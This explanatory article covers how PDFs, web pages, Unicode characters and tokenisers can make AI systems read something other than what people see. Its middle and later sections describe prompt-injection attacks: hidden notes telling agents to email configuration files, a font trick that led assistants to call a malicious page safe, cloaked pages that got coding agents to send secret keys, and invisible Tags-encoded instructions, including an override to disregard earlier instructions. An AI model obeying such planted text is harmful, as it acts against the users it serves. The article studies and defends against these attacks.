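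Academic papers are especially likely to lack information about which letters their fonts represent. A structural scan by Liu and Ming flagged font problems in 6.81% of 4,722 papers, compared with 0.24% of 5,000 PDFs from the web. They inspected 30 of the flagged papers and found no attacks. Most came from LaTeX or related typesetting tools, which often embed fonts without a Unicode table. An extractor has to infer the letters in flagged files, but it may still get them right.

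Text extracted from a PDF can be useless even when the page displays correctly. Allison gives the example of a 2002 paper on image analysis that anyone can read on screen. Copying text from it in Acrobat Reader produced gibberish, as did a common command-line extractor, but OCR recovered the text with only minor errors. A person or a program can notice gibberish, which is not true of a wrong fee.

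Tables often extract badly because most PDFs don't store them as tables. LlamaIndex explains that the file draws lines and places words separately, with nothing connecting the two. An extractor has to infer which words belong in which cell, and many tables have no lines. In the *PDF Parser Benchmark*, a small test with made-up documents, four parsers all found the 18 statistical values in a clinical trial table. Three kept all five rows intact, but PyMuPDF kept none intact. A check for missing numbers would have found no problem with PyMuPDF's output, although a reader might struggle to tell which result belonged to which group of patients.

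A PDF form field has a stored value and a separate drawn appearance. *PDF mystery*, a post by the PDF software company IDRsolutions, describes fields on two pages that shared one stored value but displayed different text, which the format permits. Spreadsheet cells can also display something different from what they store. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* includes an Excel cell that stores 1,000,000 but displays $1,000.

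Some PDFs contain two definitions of the same form, one in PDF's own format and one in a format called XFA. *Adobe Acrobat is not displaying field values when document contains XFA* (2025), a question on Adobe's user forum, describes a form whose values appeared in Firefox and Chrome but not in Acrobat. According to the accepted answer, other software had apparently filled in one definition and left the other blank. People who open such a file in different programs can therefore see different values, even when no AI system is involved.

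This could plausibly happen with US tax forms. In *Browser edited PDFs show blank fields in Acrobat Pro*, another thread on that forum, a community expert wrote in February 2026 that most documents from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) use XFA and that browsers handle them badly. PQ PDF's *AI Document Integrity*, a page advertising the company's own document scanner, claims that 43 of 44 IRS forms showed "semantic drift". The page doesn't define how large a difference counts as drift, so a misplaced label might count as much as a wrong amount. The forms also come from one agency and were probably made with similar software, so 43 failures among them are weaker evidence than 43 failures among unrelated documents. PQ PDF also reports that 502 of 1,572 files gave materially different results in different parsers, but it describes that collection as adversarial, so the rate can't be applied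 to everyday office documents.

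## Web pages, from source code to extracted text

Extracting words from a web page is easier than extracting them from a PDF, because the page's source code contains them as ordinary text. Deciding which words a visitor can see and which ones matter is harder.

### From source code to the painted page

Suppose a town's swimming pool has a web page that gives the price of a swim as £6. The page also has a menu, a photo, a timetable, and a list of questions that show their answers when clicked.

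The server sends this page as HTML, which is text with tags in angle brackets that label the parts as headings, paragraphs, links and so on. The browser turns the HTML into a tree called the document object model, or DOM. Sections are the branches, and the words are in the leaves, called text nodes. Some words in the source aren't in text nodes. The photo's description is in an attribute, a value attached to the image's tag, and a programmer's note to a colleague is in a comment, which browsers don't display.

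Style rules, written in a language called CSS, control how each part looks, including its size, colour and position. They can also hide a part, which is how the answers stay off the screen until someone clicks. They can add words too. If a rule puts "Closed" beside Monday in the timetable, visitors see the word even though it has no text node.

Many pages also contain scripts, programs that run in the browser and can change the tree. In the source, the pool's timetable might be an empty box that a script fills from the booking system. The browser works out the layout, paints the page, and repaints it whenever a script or a click changes something.

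### What a simple extractor keeps

The simplest extractors keep every text node and ignore the style rules. On the pool's page, such a program would return the price, the menu and all the collapsed answers. It would miss the photo's description and the word "Closed", which exists only in a style rule. It would also miss the timetable unless it ran the script.

Arcjet, a company that makes security tools for developers, built test pages and found that some AI assistants run scripts, apply style rules and remove hidden elements, while others don't. The company says these results are early and need checking.

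Two tools from the same company can also differ. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, by the developer rhyannonjoy, reports no style code in what Anthropic's programming interface passed to the model. In Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, style code had used up all the space allowed for the page. The first finding rests on Claude's own description of what it received, which is weaker evidence than a log.

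If a page depends entirely on scripts, an extractor that doesn't run them has nothing useful to return. Foley (2026) flagged 23 such pages out of 2,008 in *WCXB*, a benchmark for web extractors. He gave extractors full marks for returning nothing on these pages and no marks for returning clutter. That seems right, because an empty result shows that something went wrong, whereas a menu and a cookie notice could be mistaken for a short page.

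### How Trafilatura finds the main text

Keeping every text node would mix the pool's price in with menu items and footers. Many pipelines therefore use a main-content extractor, which tries to return only the part of the page that visitors came for. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trafilatura, a popular open-source extractor, was used to build FineWeb and RefinedWeb, two large public datasets for training language models. Trafilatura's mistakes can affect what a model learns in training as well as what the model reads for a user.

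According to NVIDIA, which includes Trafilatura in its own data tools, Trafilatura first uses rules based on position in the tree to exclude parts such as navigation bars and find the body of the article. It then assesses what remains by element type, text length and link density, the proportion of the text that consists of links. Length and link density favor a paragraph about the pool's history, which is longer and may have no links, over a menu, which is short and almost all links.

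If the text Trafilatura extracts is too short, it runs two other extractors, readability and jusText, as a fallback, according to its *Python usage*. Developers can get different text from the same page by choosing a precision setting, which discards more, or a recall setting, which keeps more. Trafilatura includes tables and readers' comments by default, but it keeps image descriptions only on request.

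Length and link density are reasonable clues to what matters on a page, but they don't indicate whether anyone can see it. A long hidden paragraph with no links could score well on both, while a visible "£6" in a small box of links could score badly.

### What main-content extractors lose

Foley tested 13 extractors on seven types of page. He scored each extractor by F1, which combines the share of the words it extracted that belong to the main content with the share of the main content it recovered. A perfect score is 1. The figures below come from the 1,497 pages in his development set. The third column gives the best score among the six extractors for which he reports results by page type.

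| Page type | Trafilatura | Best of six | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.924 | 0.932 | Sidebars and links to related articles |
| Documentation | 0.888 | 0.931 | Contents lists that get mixed into the text |
| Service page | 0.751 | 0.843 | Content spread over many separate sections |
| Forum | 0.575 | 0.794 | Posts that look like comments, which extractors discard |
| Product | 0.562 | 0.670 | Details stored in a block of data for machines |
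| Listing | 0.550 | 0.710 | Extractors that keep one item and drop the rest |
| Collection | 0.518 | 0.713 | Filters and menus mixed in with the products |

Trafilatura does well on news articles and much worse on pages where people compare products or discuss a problem. Foley also checked the extracted text for phrases that a correct extraction should contain and phrases it should leave out. Trafilatura returned 69.5% of the required phrases and 6.6% of the unwanted ones. Resiliparse, a less selective extractor, returned 74.5% of the required phrases and 22.8% of the unwanted ones. Goose3 returned only 2.4% of the unwanted phrases but missed half of the required ones.

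Foley's own extractor, which he had tuned on the development set, scored highest overall. It also led on 511 pages he had held out, scoring 0.903 to Trafilatura's 0.841. His interest in a competing extractor doesn't explain why Trafilatura scores so much lower on forums than on articles. A bigger limitation is that the correct answers came from the HTML source. Claude drafted them, other Claude models reviewed them, and one person made the final decisions. The scores therefore measure how much of the source's main text an extractor recovered, and that text only roughly matches what a visitor sees on the screen. The scores also don't depend on word order, so swapping two prices wouldn't lower an extractor's score.

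Extraction programs handle tables especially poorly. In the sample that Li and colleagues examined, jusText generally removed tables, Trafilatura sometimes lost the contents of cells, and Resiliparse sometimes merged columns. They then extracted the same table-rich pages with each program and trained a language model on each program's output. On a test of questions about Wikipedia tables, the model trained on Resiliparse's text scored 11.9%, compared with 3.7% for Trafilatura's and 1.6% for jusText's.

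*PACE* (2026) reports an extreme case, a set of financial pages on which Trafilatura recovered none of the tables and scored 0.000, while the paper's own system scored 0.919. *AICC* (2025) shows examples in which Trafilatura dropped mathematical formulas and removed indentation from code. Both papers promote a rival extractor. *PACE* also used GPT-5.4 to produce the reference tables, and *AICC*'s examples are hand-picked. Their criticism of how Trafilatura handles tables is still credible, because Li and colleagues found similar faults and were not promoting an extractor of their own.

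If the pool's timetable were lost in this way, an assistant might report that the page gives no opening hours, and a user could easily believe it.

### Six notes on a page about bins

Extractors also return text that visitors can't see. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes a small test of this that he ran on his home multi-agent system on 15 September 2026. He published a fake council page about bin collections and planted six notes for AI systems in it.

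| Where Saxton put the note | Could a sighted visitor see it? | Did it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A comment in the HTML | No | No |
| The description of an image | No | No |
| A block that a style rule keeps off the screen | No | Yes |
| White text on a white background | No | Yes |
| An element one pixel in size | No | Yes |
| A note openly addressed to AI assistants | Yes | Yes |

Simple extractors keep only text nodes, so this one left out the comment and the image description. It kept the other four notes, which looked no different from the collection days in the extracted text. Only three of these four involve a representation gap, because the last note was visible on the page.

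Together, the six notes contained instructions to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell Saxton that the subscription was free. He asked about the bins from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three times, the AI system gave the correct prices and days, listed the four notes as untrusted text, and acted on none of them. He then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents and found none.

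This result is encouraging, but it comes from one page on one person's system, and Saxton doesn't rely on it. He points out that the model could have complied and that the next page will use different words. His safeguard is a program outside the model. Once any part of the system has read a web page, the program blocks that part from writing, sending or running anything.

That safeguard limits what an agent can do, but it can't prevent a wrong answer. Saxton's notes were also easy to recognise, because each told the assistant to do something and most had nothing to do with bins. Neither the safeguard nor the model's refusal would help against a plain false claim like the ones Liu and Ming planted in PDFs.

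Another option is to filter out hidden text, as long as the filter keeps the useful kinds. PixieBrix, a company that makes browser extensions, offers a filter that removes text people can't see before an agent reads the page. According to PixieBrix's *Rules reference*, the filter keeps text meant only for screen readers, partly because the prices in Amazon's search results depend on it. It also doesn't remove collapsed menus and tabs, so that they keep working.

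### Fonts that change the words

A web page can supply its own font, so it can have the same mismatch between displayed shapes and underlying letters that Markwood and colleagues exploited in PDFs. The words displayed can then differ entirely from the page's text nodes, without any script.

The browser security company LayerX built a web page to test AI assistants. Its text nodes contained fan fiction about a video game, which visitors couldn't see, and a run of meaningless characters. The font displayed those characters as readable English, so visitors saw a message encouraging them to take steps that would give an attacker control of their computers. In December 2025, LayerX asked 11 assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma) whether the page was safe. All of them said it posed no security concern, and in many cases they encouraged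 the user to follow the steps.

In the terms used earlier, this is mainly a failure of completeness. Saxton's models read more than the visitor could see, whereas these assistants never received the only message the visitor saw. Nobody had to trick them into following an instruction. They gave a plausible assessment of some fan fiction, and the user took it as an assessment of that message.

LayerX tested only assistants that read the HTML without rendering the page, so its results don't support its claim that the technique can compromise every AI system on the market. An assistant that worked from an image of the page should get the same message as the user. LayerX doesn't give the number of attempts or the model versions. There seems to be no published retest, so the result may no longer hold for all 11 assistants.

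LayerX reported the problem in mid-December 2025 and lists replies from seven companies.

| Company | Outcome | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted on 17 December | Opened a case with its security response team |
| Google | Accepted on 17 December as high priority, closed on 27 January 2026 | Relies too much on social engineering, with no significant harm identified |
| Anthropic | Closed on 16 December | Social engineering is out of scope |
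| Dia's developer | Closed on 16 December | Out of scope unless the attack steals data or takes unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI | Closed on 17 December | Out of scope and lacking the required impact |
| Perplexity | Closed on 17 December | A known limitation of language models and not a security flaw |
| xAI | Closed on 17 December | Model issues are out of scope |

LayerX credits Microsoft alone with fully addressing the issue but doesn't describe the fix.

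The rejections are defensible as decisions about the scope of a security reporting programme, since nobody broke into the companies' systems and the attack works only if users run the commands themselves. Perplexity compared it to following bad advice on any website. But the user in this scenario was careful enough to ask an assistant for a second opinion, and its answer makes the bad advice more convincing. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) likens the page to ClickFix scams, in which criminals persuade people to infect their own devices.

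LayerX recommends that an assistant avoid calling a page safe if it can't render the page or examine its fonts. This would help even without new detection software. The assistant could say that it has read only the underlying text, so the user would at least know that the message on the screen hasn't been checked.

Fonts can also make a page look harmless to a person while a model reads something different. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025), a study by Xiong and colleagues, examines fonts altered so that one character's code displays another character's shape. As in PDFs, a filter for hidden text won't find such substitutions.

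### One address, two pages

In all of these cases, the visitor and the AI system receive the same file. With cloaking, the server sends them different ones.

Cloaking began as a way to fool search engines. A site would show a page full of popular search terms to the crawler, the program that collects pages for a search engine's index, and show people something else. Google gives the example of a site that shows search engines a page about travel destinations and shows users one about discount drugs. In 2006 Google removed BMW's German site from its results for a related practice, using doorway pages, which are made to attract searches and then send visitors to another page. Some sites also used cloaking honestly, to give crawlers a text version of animations or videos that search engines couldn't read.

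To cloak a page, a server has to recognise who is requesting it. Each request normally includes the name of the browser or crawler and comes from an internet address that may belong to a data centre or a home. The server can also check whether the visitor runs scripts, and combine details such as screen size and installed fonts into a browser fingerprint. Zychlinski (2025) argues in *A Whole New World* that AI agents are easier to recognise than people because many of them run on the same automation software. Some companies, including OpenAI, also publish ways to identify their agents.

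Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, built an internal website to show how an attacker could use this. Human visitors saw ordinary technical documentation. When the server recognised an AI agent, it sent a different page, with instructions for the agent to prove its identity using a secret key stored on the user's computer. He tested the coding tool Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attack succeeded with all three. He doesn't report how many times he tested each model.

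Saxton's later test does not show that newer models have solved this problem. The requests in his notes were for things that a question about bins could never require, whereas instructions to provide a key are common in software documentation, so the request on Zychlinski's page looked more like part of the job. The version of the page served to the agent also did not need hidden text, so a filter for hidden text would have had nothing to remove. A user who opened the same address to check would have seen only the harmless version.

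Zychlinski suggests that agents could vary their fingerprints to blend in with people. This would make cloaking harder, but it would also hide agents from sites with an honest reason to recognise them. Many sites now want to keep AI crawlers out. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began blocking them by default in July 2025. The paper cites Cloudflare figures from the middle of that year, when Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 for Anthropic's. Blocking treats people and machines differently, but it does so openly, so a blocked assistant can tell its user that it couldn't read the page.

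### Copies made for machines

Other sites offer a separate version of their pages for machines, usually in Markdown, which is plain text with a few symbols for headings, links and lists. A Markdown copy of the pool's page could give the price and timetable without the menus, scripts and style code, so a model would need fewer tokens to read it. Cloudflare can make such copies automatically.

John Mueller, who advises website owners for Google Search, has called the practice "a stupid idea", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Mueller Calls Markdown-For-Bots Idea ‘A Stupid Idea’*. The marketing news site PPC Land quoted him arguing that language models have trained on normal web pages from the beginning and asking why they would want "a page that no user sees". Search Engine Journal reported that the only crawlers that requested Markdown files on his own test sites were search-marketing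 tools, and it found no evidence that such copies make AI systems cite a site more often.

These are good reasons not to expect a Markdown copy to improve a page's position in search results. They are less convincing for an assistant that opens a page to answer a question, because it may be able to read only a limited amount of text. In rhyannonjoy's account of Claude Code, style code left no room for the page's content, and a Markdown copy would have avoided that.

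The greater risk is that the Markdown files no longer match what users see, a concern the search consultant Lily Ray raised in a February 2026 post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. If the pool raises its price to £7 and nobody updates the copy, assistants will keep quoting £6. Generating the copy from the page on each request would prevent this, but the converter is itself an extractor and could still lose the timetable.

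Google's current spam policies define cloaking as showing different content to users and search engines with the intent to manipulate rankings and mislead users. They don't prohibit separate versions of a page in themselves. PPC Land claimed in a headline that separate Markdown pages for AI violate search policies, which goes further than the written rule. Google also doesn't count a paywall as cloaking if its crawler sees the full article as a subscriber would and the site follows Google's paywall guidance.

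The policy on hidden text also depends on purpose. It prohibits white text on a white background, text positioned off the screen and similar devices when a site uses them solely to manipulate search engines. It allows sections that open on a click, slideshows, pop-up explanations, and text that helps people who use screen readers. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover AI-generated responses in its search results. PPC Land explained that this applied existing rules rather than adding new ones.

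Intent is a sensible test for deciding whether to penalise a site, but it is less useful for protecting people who rely on an assistant. The pool's outdated copy gives them the wrong price without breaking any rule about intent. A machine version serves these people if it makes the same claims as the page about anything both cover, and if they can find and open it themselves. The pool's copy could omit the menu or add the depth of the water and still meet this standard. The pool would be deceiving people if the copy gave assistants a lower price or praised the pool in terms the public page never used.

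Google's rules also apply only to Google Search, where the penalty is a lower ranking or removal from the results. A site operator who wants to mislead a coding agent or a shopping assistant may not care about either penalty. In Zychlinski's design, the server gives Google's crawler the same harmless page that human visitors get, so Google would find no mismatch.

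## Characters and tokens

With cloaking, a person and an AI system receive different files. They can also read different things in the same file, even when the extractor copies every character correctly, because some characters look alike to a person and others are invisible.

### From glyph to token

The shape on the screen is a glyph. The computer stores a code point, the number the Unicode standard assigns to each character. The Latin letter a is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter а, which Russian uses, is U+0430. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "homoglyphs" for such look-alikes.

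Software saves code points in a file as bytes, usually with a scheme called UTF-8. Unaccented Latin letters, digits, spaces and basic punctuation belong to an older standard called ASCII, and each ASCII character takes one byte in UTF-8. All other characters take two, three or four. The word "pay" takes three bytes, but it takes four if the middle letter is a Cyrillic а, although a reader sees the same word.

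A tokeniser then groups the bytes into tokens. Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) or something close to it. Before the model's training, a program scans a large amount of text, finds the pair of neighbouring bytes that occurs most often, and adds it to a list of tokens. It repeats this, treating each merged pair as a single unit, until the list reaches a chosen size, often around 100,000 tokens. It might merge "p" and "a" into "pa", and later "pa" and "y" into "pay". Common words end up as one token and rare ones as several.

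Single bytes stay on the list, so the tokeniser can encode a character that was rare or absent in its training text as that character's bytes. The merges that build the normal word "pay" don't apply to the version with a Cyrillic letter, so a model would probably receive it as three tokens, one per letter, instead of one very common token.

Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, ran 130 invisible characters through ten tokenisers. In GPT-4o's tokeniser, 64 of the characters added four tokens each and 42 added three. Most invisible characters take three or four bytes, so the tokeniser apparently encoded many of them byte by byte. An invisible character can therefore take up more of the model's input than a common English word. Only one tokeniser, from the older model T5-small, ignored any of the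 characters, and it ignored six.

### Two ways to write é

Unicode can write é as a single code point or as a plain e followed by a code point that adds the accent. If a search compares code points directly, someone who types "café" one way won't find it written the other way.

An accented e can be stored as one code point or as an e followed by a separate accent. The Unicode Consortium, which publishes the standard, tells programmers always to treat the two as equal. The usual method is normalisation, which converts text to one agreed form. NFC combines the e and its accent into one code point, and NFD separates them. A reader would see the same word in either form.

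A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces characters that Unicode treats as variants of others. It splits joined letters, so a search for "off" would now work in the PDF that stored "ff" as one character. But it also changes superscript digits to ordinary ones, so 10² becomes 102.

Suppose the council adds a footnote to its garden waste notice, so the fee is printed as £52¹. If the small 1 is a superscript character, the extractor can copy it correctly, but a cleaning step that applies NFKC will then change the fee to £521. This is a material difference, even though every step worked as its programmers intended.

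The Unicode Consortium suggests NFKC for loose matching, such as a search that should ignore small variations. UnicodeFYI's *Compatibility Equivalence*, a reference page for programmers, warns against using it where formatting carries meaning. A pipeline can avoid the problem by searching a normalised copy and giving the model the original text. But this only helps with true superscript characters. Many Word and PDF files use an ordinary digit and display it smaller and higher, so plain text extraction would produce £521 even without normalisation.

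Normalisation leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. Nemecek and colleagues describe other Unicode defences against look-alikes. One flags words that mix alphabets. Another maps look-alikes to a shared form so that software can compare strings by appearance. This mapping is useful for checking web addresses, but a pipeline that applied it to a Russian document would replace genuine Russian letters with Latin ones.

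### Invisible characters that do a job

Some characters have no shape because they control how their neighbours look. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that the zero-width non-joiner separates two characters that would otherwise join. Persian, which uses the Arabic script, needs it inside many words. The zero-width joiner does the opposite. The first syllable of "Sri Lanka" needs one when written in Sinhala, one of the country's languages. Many emoji also need joiners. For example, a family emoji can be made of separate emoji of people with joiners between them.

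Other invisible characters control the direction of text. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, but numbers and English names within them run from left to right. Software stores the characters in the order people read them and uses a set of rules to work out where each appears. The rules sometimes put a bracket or full stop on the wrong side of an English name, and an author can correct this with a direction mark. A stronger mark, called an override, makes a whole passage run in one direction whatever it contains.

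Deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text. Persian letters would join where they shouldn't, a Sinhala syllable would split into separate parts, and a family emoji would turn into several separate people. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, a study of whether AI models follow invisible instructions, Graves (2026) recommends removing only suspicious sequences of zero-width characters. He also recommends removing the entire Tags block, whose invisible characters mirror the ordinary alphabet. A minor drawback is that this would break the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which use Tags.

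Unusual spaces and invisible characters can also appear by accident. Nemecek and colleagues recount that in April 2025 the education company Rumi found narrow no-break spaces, which look like ordinary spaces, in long answers from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. People thought they were a secret watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. A simple search for a phrase typed with ordinary spaces could miss the same phrase in one of those answers.

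### Four kinds of deceptive character

Researchers were studying these mismatches before chatbots became popular. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that replacing letters with similar-looking ones made language software perform much worse but hardly affected human readers. *Fall of Giants* (2021) tested zero-width characters, which criminals had already used in 2018 to get malicious links past Microsoft's email filters.

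Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues gave the first systematic account of these mismatches in *Bad Characters* (2021), published at a security conference in 2022. They sorted them into four kinds. The examples below are simplified.

| Kind | What a person sees | What software receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | pay | "pay" with an extra character inside it |
| Homoglyph | pay | "pay" with a Cyrillic а |
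| Reordering | 52 | "25" with marks that reverse it on the screen |
| Deletion | Goodbye World | "Hello", a control character that returns to the start of the line, and "Goodbye World" |

Boucher and colleagues tested eight models on five tasks, including translation and detecting abusive comments, making up to five changes to each text. In one task, a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The researchers could make the model give the answer they chose in up to 80% of cases, compared with about a third by chance. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's detector for abusive comments by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on that detector or on two other models, probably because their tokenisers discarded them.

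These models were much smaller than current assistants, and some older systems replaced any unfamiliar character with a single placeholder for unknown text. Large models now handle such text better. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models could restore text containing substitutes such as α for a. GPT-5 restored 91% of the texts exactly and GPT-4 restored 79%, while a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, restored none.

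A large model might therefore read the altered "pay" correctly if it received the passage. But an exact keyword search would still miss the word, so the passage might never reach the model. Boucher and colleagues suggest that a dishonest company could use this to keep bad news in its financial filings out of analysts' search results.

They also tried drawing the text as an image and reading it back with OCR. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the translation score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the OCR sometimes misread the text.

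### Receiving characters and acting on them

An invisible instruction can change an answer only if its characters reach the model and the model acts on them. If the answer shows no sign of the instruction, either step could have failed.

Li, Eichler and colleagues studied the first step, looking for characters that survive ordinary processing so that authors could mark their work invisibly and later detect whether someone had trained a model on it. All 130 characters they tested survived in posts and documents on four websites, including Wikipedia and Reddit, although some appeared as written-out codes in the page source. PDFs preserved far fewer, at most 20 with one font and 2 with another. When the researchers asked chatbots to repeat text containing the characters, DeepSeek repeated all 130, but ChatGPT repeated only 32, or 33 from an uploaded file. The repeated characters must have reached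 the model, but the missing ones may have too, since the model could have left them out of its reply.

Graves studied the second step. He wrote 30 trivia questions and hid in each an instruction to give a different answer. He encoded the instructions in two ways. One represented each letter as a pattern of two zero-width characters, and the other used Tags. There were four levels of hint:

1. The model received no hint.
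2. The system prompt named the characters and told the model that they encoded an instruction.
3. The system prompt also explained how to decode them.
4. The explanation stayed the same, but the hidden instruction told the model to disregard its earlier instructions.

Graves tested each model with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 answers. The table shows how often the models gave only the hidden answer, across all hint levels.

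| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Zero-width encoding | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The last two columns combine runs with and without the tool. The tool made such a difference because a model could write a short program to decode the characters instead of working them out itself.

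The 71.2% for Sonnet 4 isn't an estimate of compliance with an ordinary document, because three of the four levels included hints about the hidden text. With neither hints nor the tool, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hints, compliance was between 0% and 11%. Opus 4 reached 100% on Tags when it had both the tool and a hint. Graves concludes that the high rates measure the ability to decode hidden text on request. Someone who controls only a document usually can't add a hint to the system prompt, although Graves notes that an attacker who controls a tool's description might be able to.

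At the fourth level, which told the model to disregard its instructions, Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 complied less often than with the milder wording, but Sonnet 4's compliance rate rose from 43.7% to 59.6%.

In a more recent study, *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) found much higher compliance without hints. They hid instructions in school assignments so that teachers could spot answers copied from a chatbot. The instructions, written in Tags, asked the model to add a reminder about academic honesty and a code word. In tests up to 31 July 2026, Claude, Gemini, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-235B included the code word in all 12 trials, according to the paper, though its ratings also draw on reports by companies and other researchers.

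The two studies, which seem to disagree about Claude, counted different things. Graves counted an answer only if it gave the hidden word and omitted the correct answer, whereas Aiersilan and colleagues counted any answer with the code word. A model can also complete an assignment while adding a code word, whereas giving the wrong answer to a trivia question means failing to do what the user asked. This may explain much of the gap between the results, although neither study tested it.

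Aiersilan and colleagues also tried to separate the two steps. They report that Qwen2.5-72B received the characters but never acted on them. GPT-5 models never produced the code word, which the researchers attribute to a filter in ChatGPT. That may be right, but GPT-5.2 also ignored Tags almost completely in Graves's tests, which used OpenAI's programming interface and may have bypassed any such filter. The researchers attribute the failures of Llama 3 and Mistral's larger models to tokenisers. This explanation is less convincing, because Li, Eichler and colleagues found that the tokenisers of an earlier Mistral model and an open copy of Llama kept every invisible character.

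Claude Opus 5 gave the clearest example of a model receiving an instruction without following it. It told the user that the message contained hidden characters, summarised the instructions in them, and said it hadn't followed them. For users of a document assistant, this is better than silent filtering because they learn that the text contains something the page doesn't show.

Users can also reduce compliance with a visible request to treat the pasted assignment only as data. Aiersilan and colleagues tested this request on 5 August 2026 with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The code word appeared in one of six trials with Grok and in none with either Gemini model. Without the request, it appeared every time.

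### Why models miscount letters

Tokens also cause trouble with ordinary words. A model might receive "strawberry" as two or three tokens, each a number that doesn't directly show its letters. The model has to learn the spelling from patterns in its training text, which is why models became known for miscounting the r's.

The tokens contain everything needed to recover the word exactly, so this isn't a representation gap in the strict sense. The model receives the letters, but in a form that makes them hard to use.

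The size of the problem now depends heavily on the model and on how much it reasons before answering. Hou and colleagues gave models practical tasks that depend on individual characters, such as masking certain digits in phone and card numbers. GPT-4 did this perfectly in 59% of cases and GPT-5 in 98%. When the models had to find every difference between two grids of symbols, GPT-4 scored 0.04 out of 1 and GPT-5 scored 0.98.

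Reasoning models such as GPT-5 do better largely because they spell the text out as they work, which gives each character its own token. This uses many more tokens. GPT-4 used an average of 79 on the grids, while GPT-5 used 6,624. When reasoning models reason less, the old mistakes can return. OpenAI's o4-mini identified diagonal lines on a game board in 97% of cases at its high reasoning setting but only 42% at its low one. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may need fewer tokens to get the same results.

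Small models are still poor at counting letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 and found that they scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word.

Missing information about spelling doesn't fully explain the failure. Hou and colleagues could recover much of the letter count from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, even though the model failed most of their tasks. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added spelling to the numbers that represent each token. Letter counting improved by 14.8%, but the model still couldn't reverse a single word and kept writing it forwards. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that even when a model receives one character at a time, it rebuilds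 whole words internally and works from those.

Most questions about documents don't depend on individual letters. The council's resident wants to know the fee, and the bakery's owner wants to know her notice period. Letters and digits matter more when the owner asks whether the serial number in her contract matches the one on the oven. An assistant could compare them with a short program, which would take less computation and be more reliable than reasoning through every character. The program would also detect a Cyrillic letter that the owner couldn't tell from a Latin one.

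## Reading the page as an image

Most of the differences described so far come from the text stored in a file. Software can avoid many of them by ignoring that text and reading an image of each page instead. But several major services send the model the stored text along with the image, and reading from images causes its own errors, some of which are harder to notice than garbled text.

### From pixels to words

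A picture of a page is a grid of pixels, each stored as numbers for its colour, and nothing in the grid identifies a group of dark pixels as a 5. Traditional OCR software finds the lines of text, separates the characters, compares each one with known character shapes, and outputs the closest match. The language model that answers the user's question then receives ordinary text.

A vision-language model can read an image of a page directly, without a separate OCR step. Software resizes the image to fit the model's limits and cuts it into small squares called patches. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, and these lists join the same sequence as the tokens of the user's question. If the user asks for a transcription, the model writes it one token at a time, and each token depends on both the patches and the text already written.

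According to Stream's *Visual Intelligence in Claude*, a guide for developers, Claude's patches are 28 pixels square and each uses one token. Claude 4.7 and later models accept pictures up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side, while earlier models shrink them to 1,568. On an A4 page scaled to 1,568 pixels, a patch covers a square about 5 mm wide, enough for two or three digits in ordinary type.

Developers can choose how many tokens Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use for the image of a PDF page. Google's *Media resolution* lists settings of about 280, 560 and 1,120 tokens. It recommends 560 and says the higher setting rarely improves text recognition in standard documents. A page crowded with tiny footnotes may still need the higher setting.

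The picture contains only what the renderer painted. If the bakery's contract includes an extra clause in fully transparent type or beyond the edge of the page, the clause doesn't appear in the picture, so a model that receives only the picture can't read it. Nor can it read words under an opaque black box. An altered Unicode table can't turn the council's £52 into £62, because software that reads shapes doesn't use the table. The picture also leaves out useful material, such as the oven's model number in the image description.

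### Gemini at 80 pages and at 120

Liu and Ming provide the best evidence that image reading closes these gaps. In tests of services available in March 2026, they uploaded one-page PDFs containing their 25 gaps to Gemini 3's web chat, and none affected its answers. When they used Gemini 3 through Google's programming interface, 12 of the 25 affected its answers, including 10 of the 11 that use hidden text. This is probably because the web chat read only pictures of the pages, while the programming interface also gave the model the extracted text.

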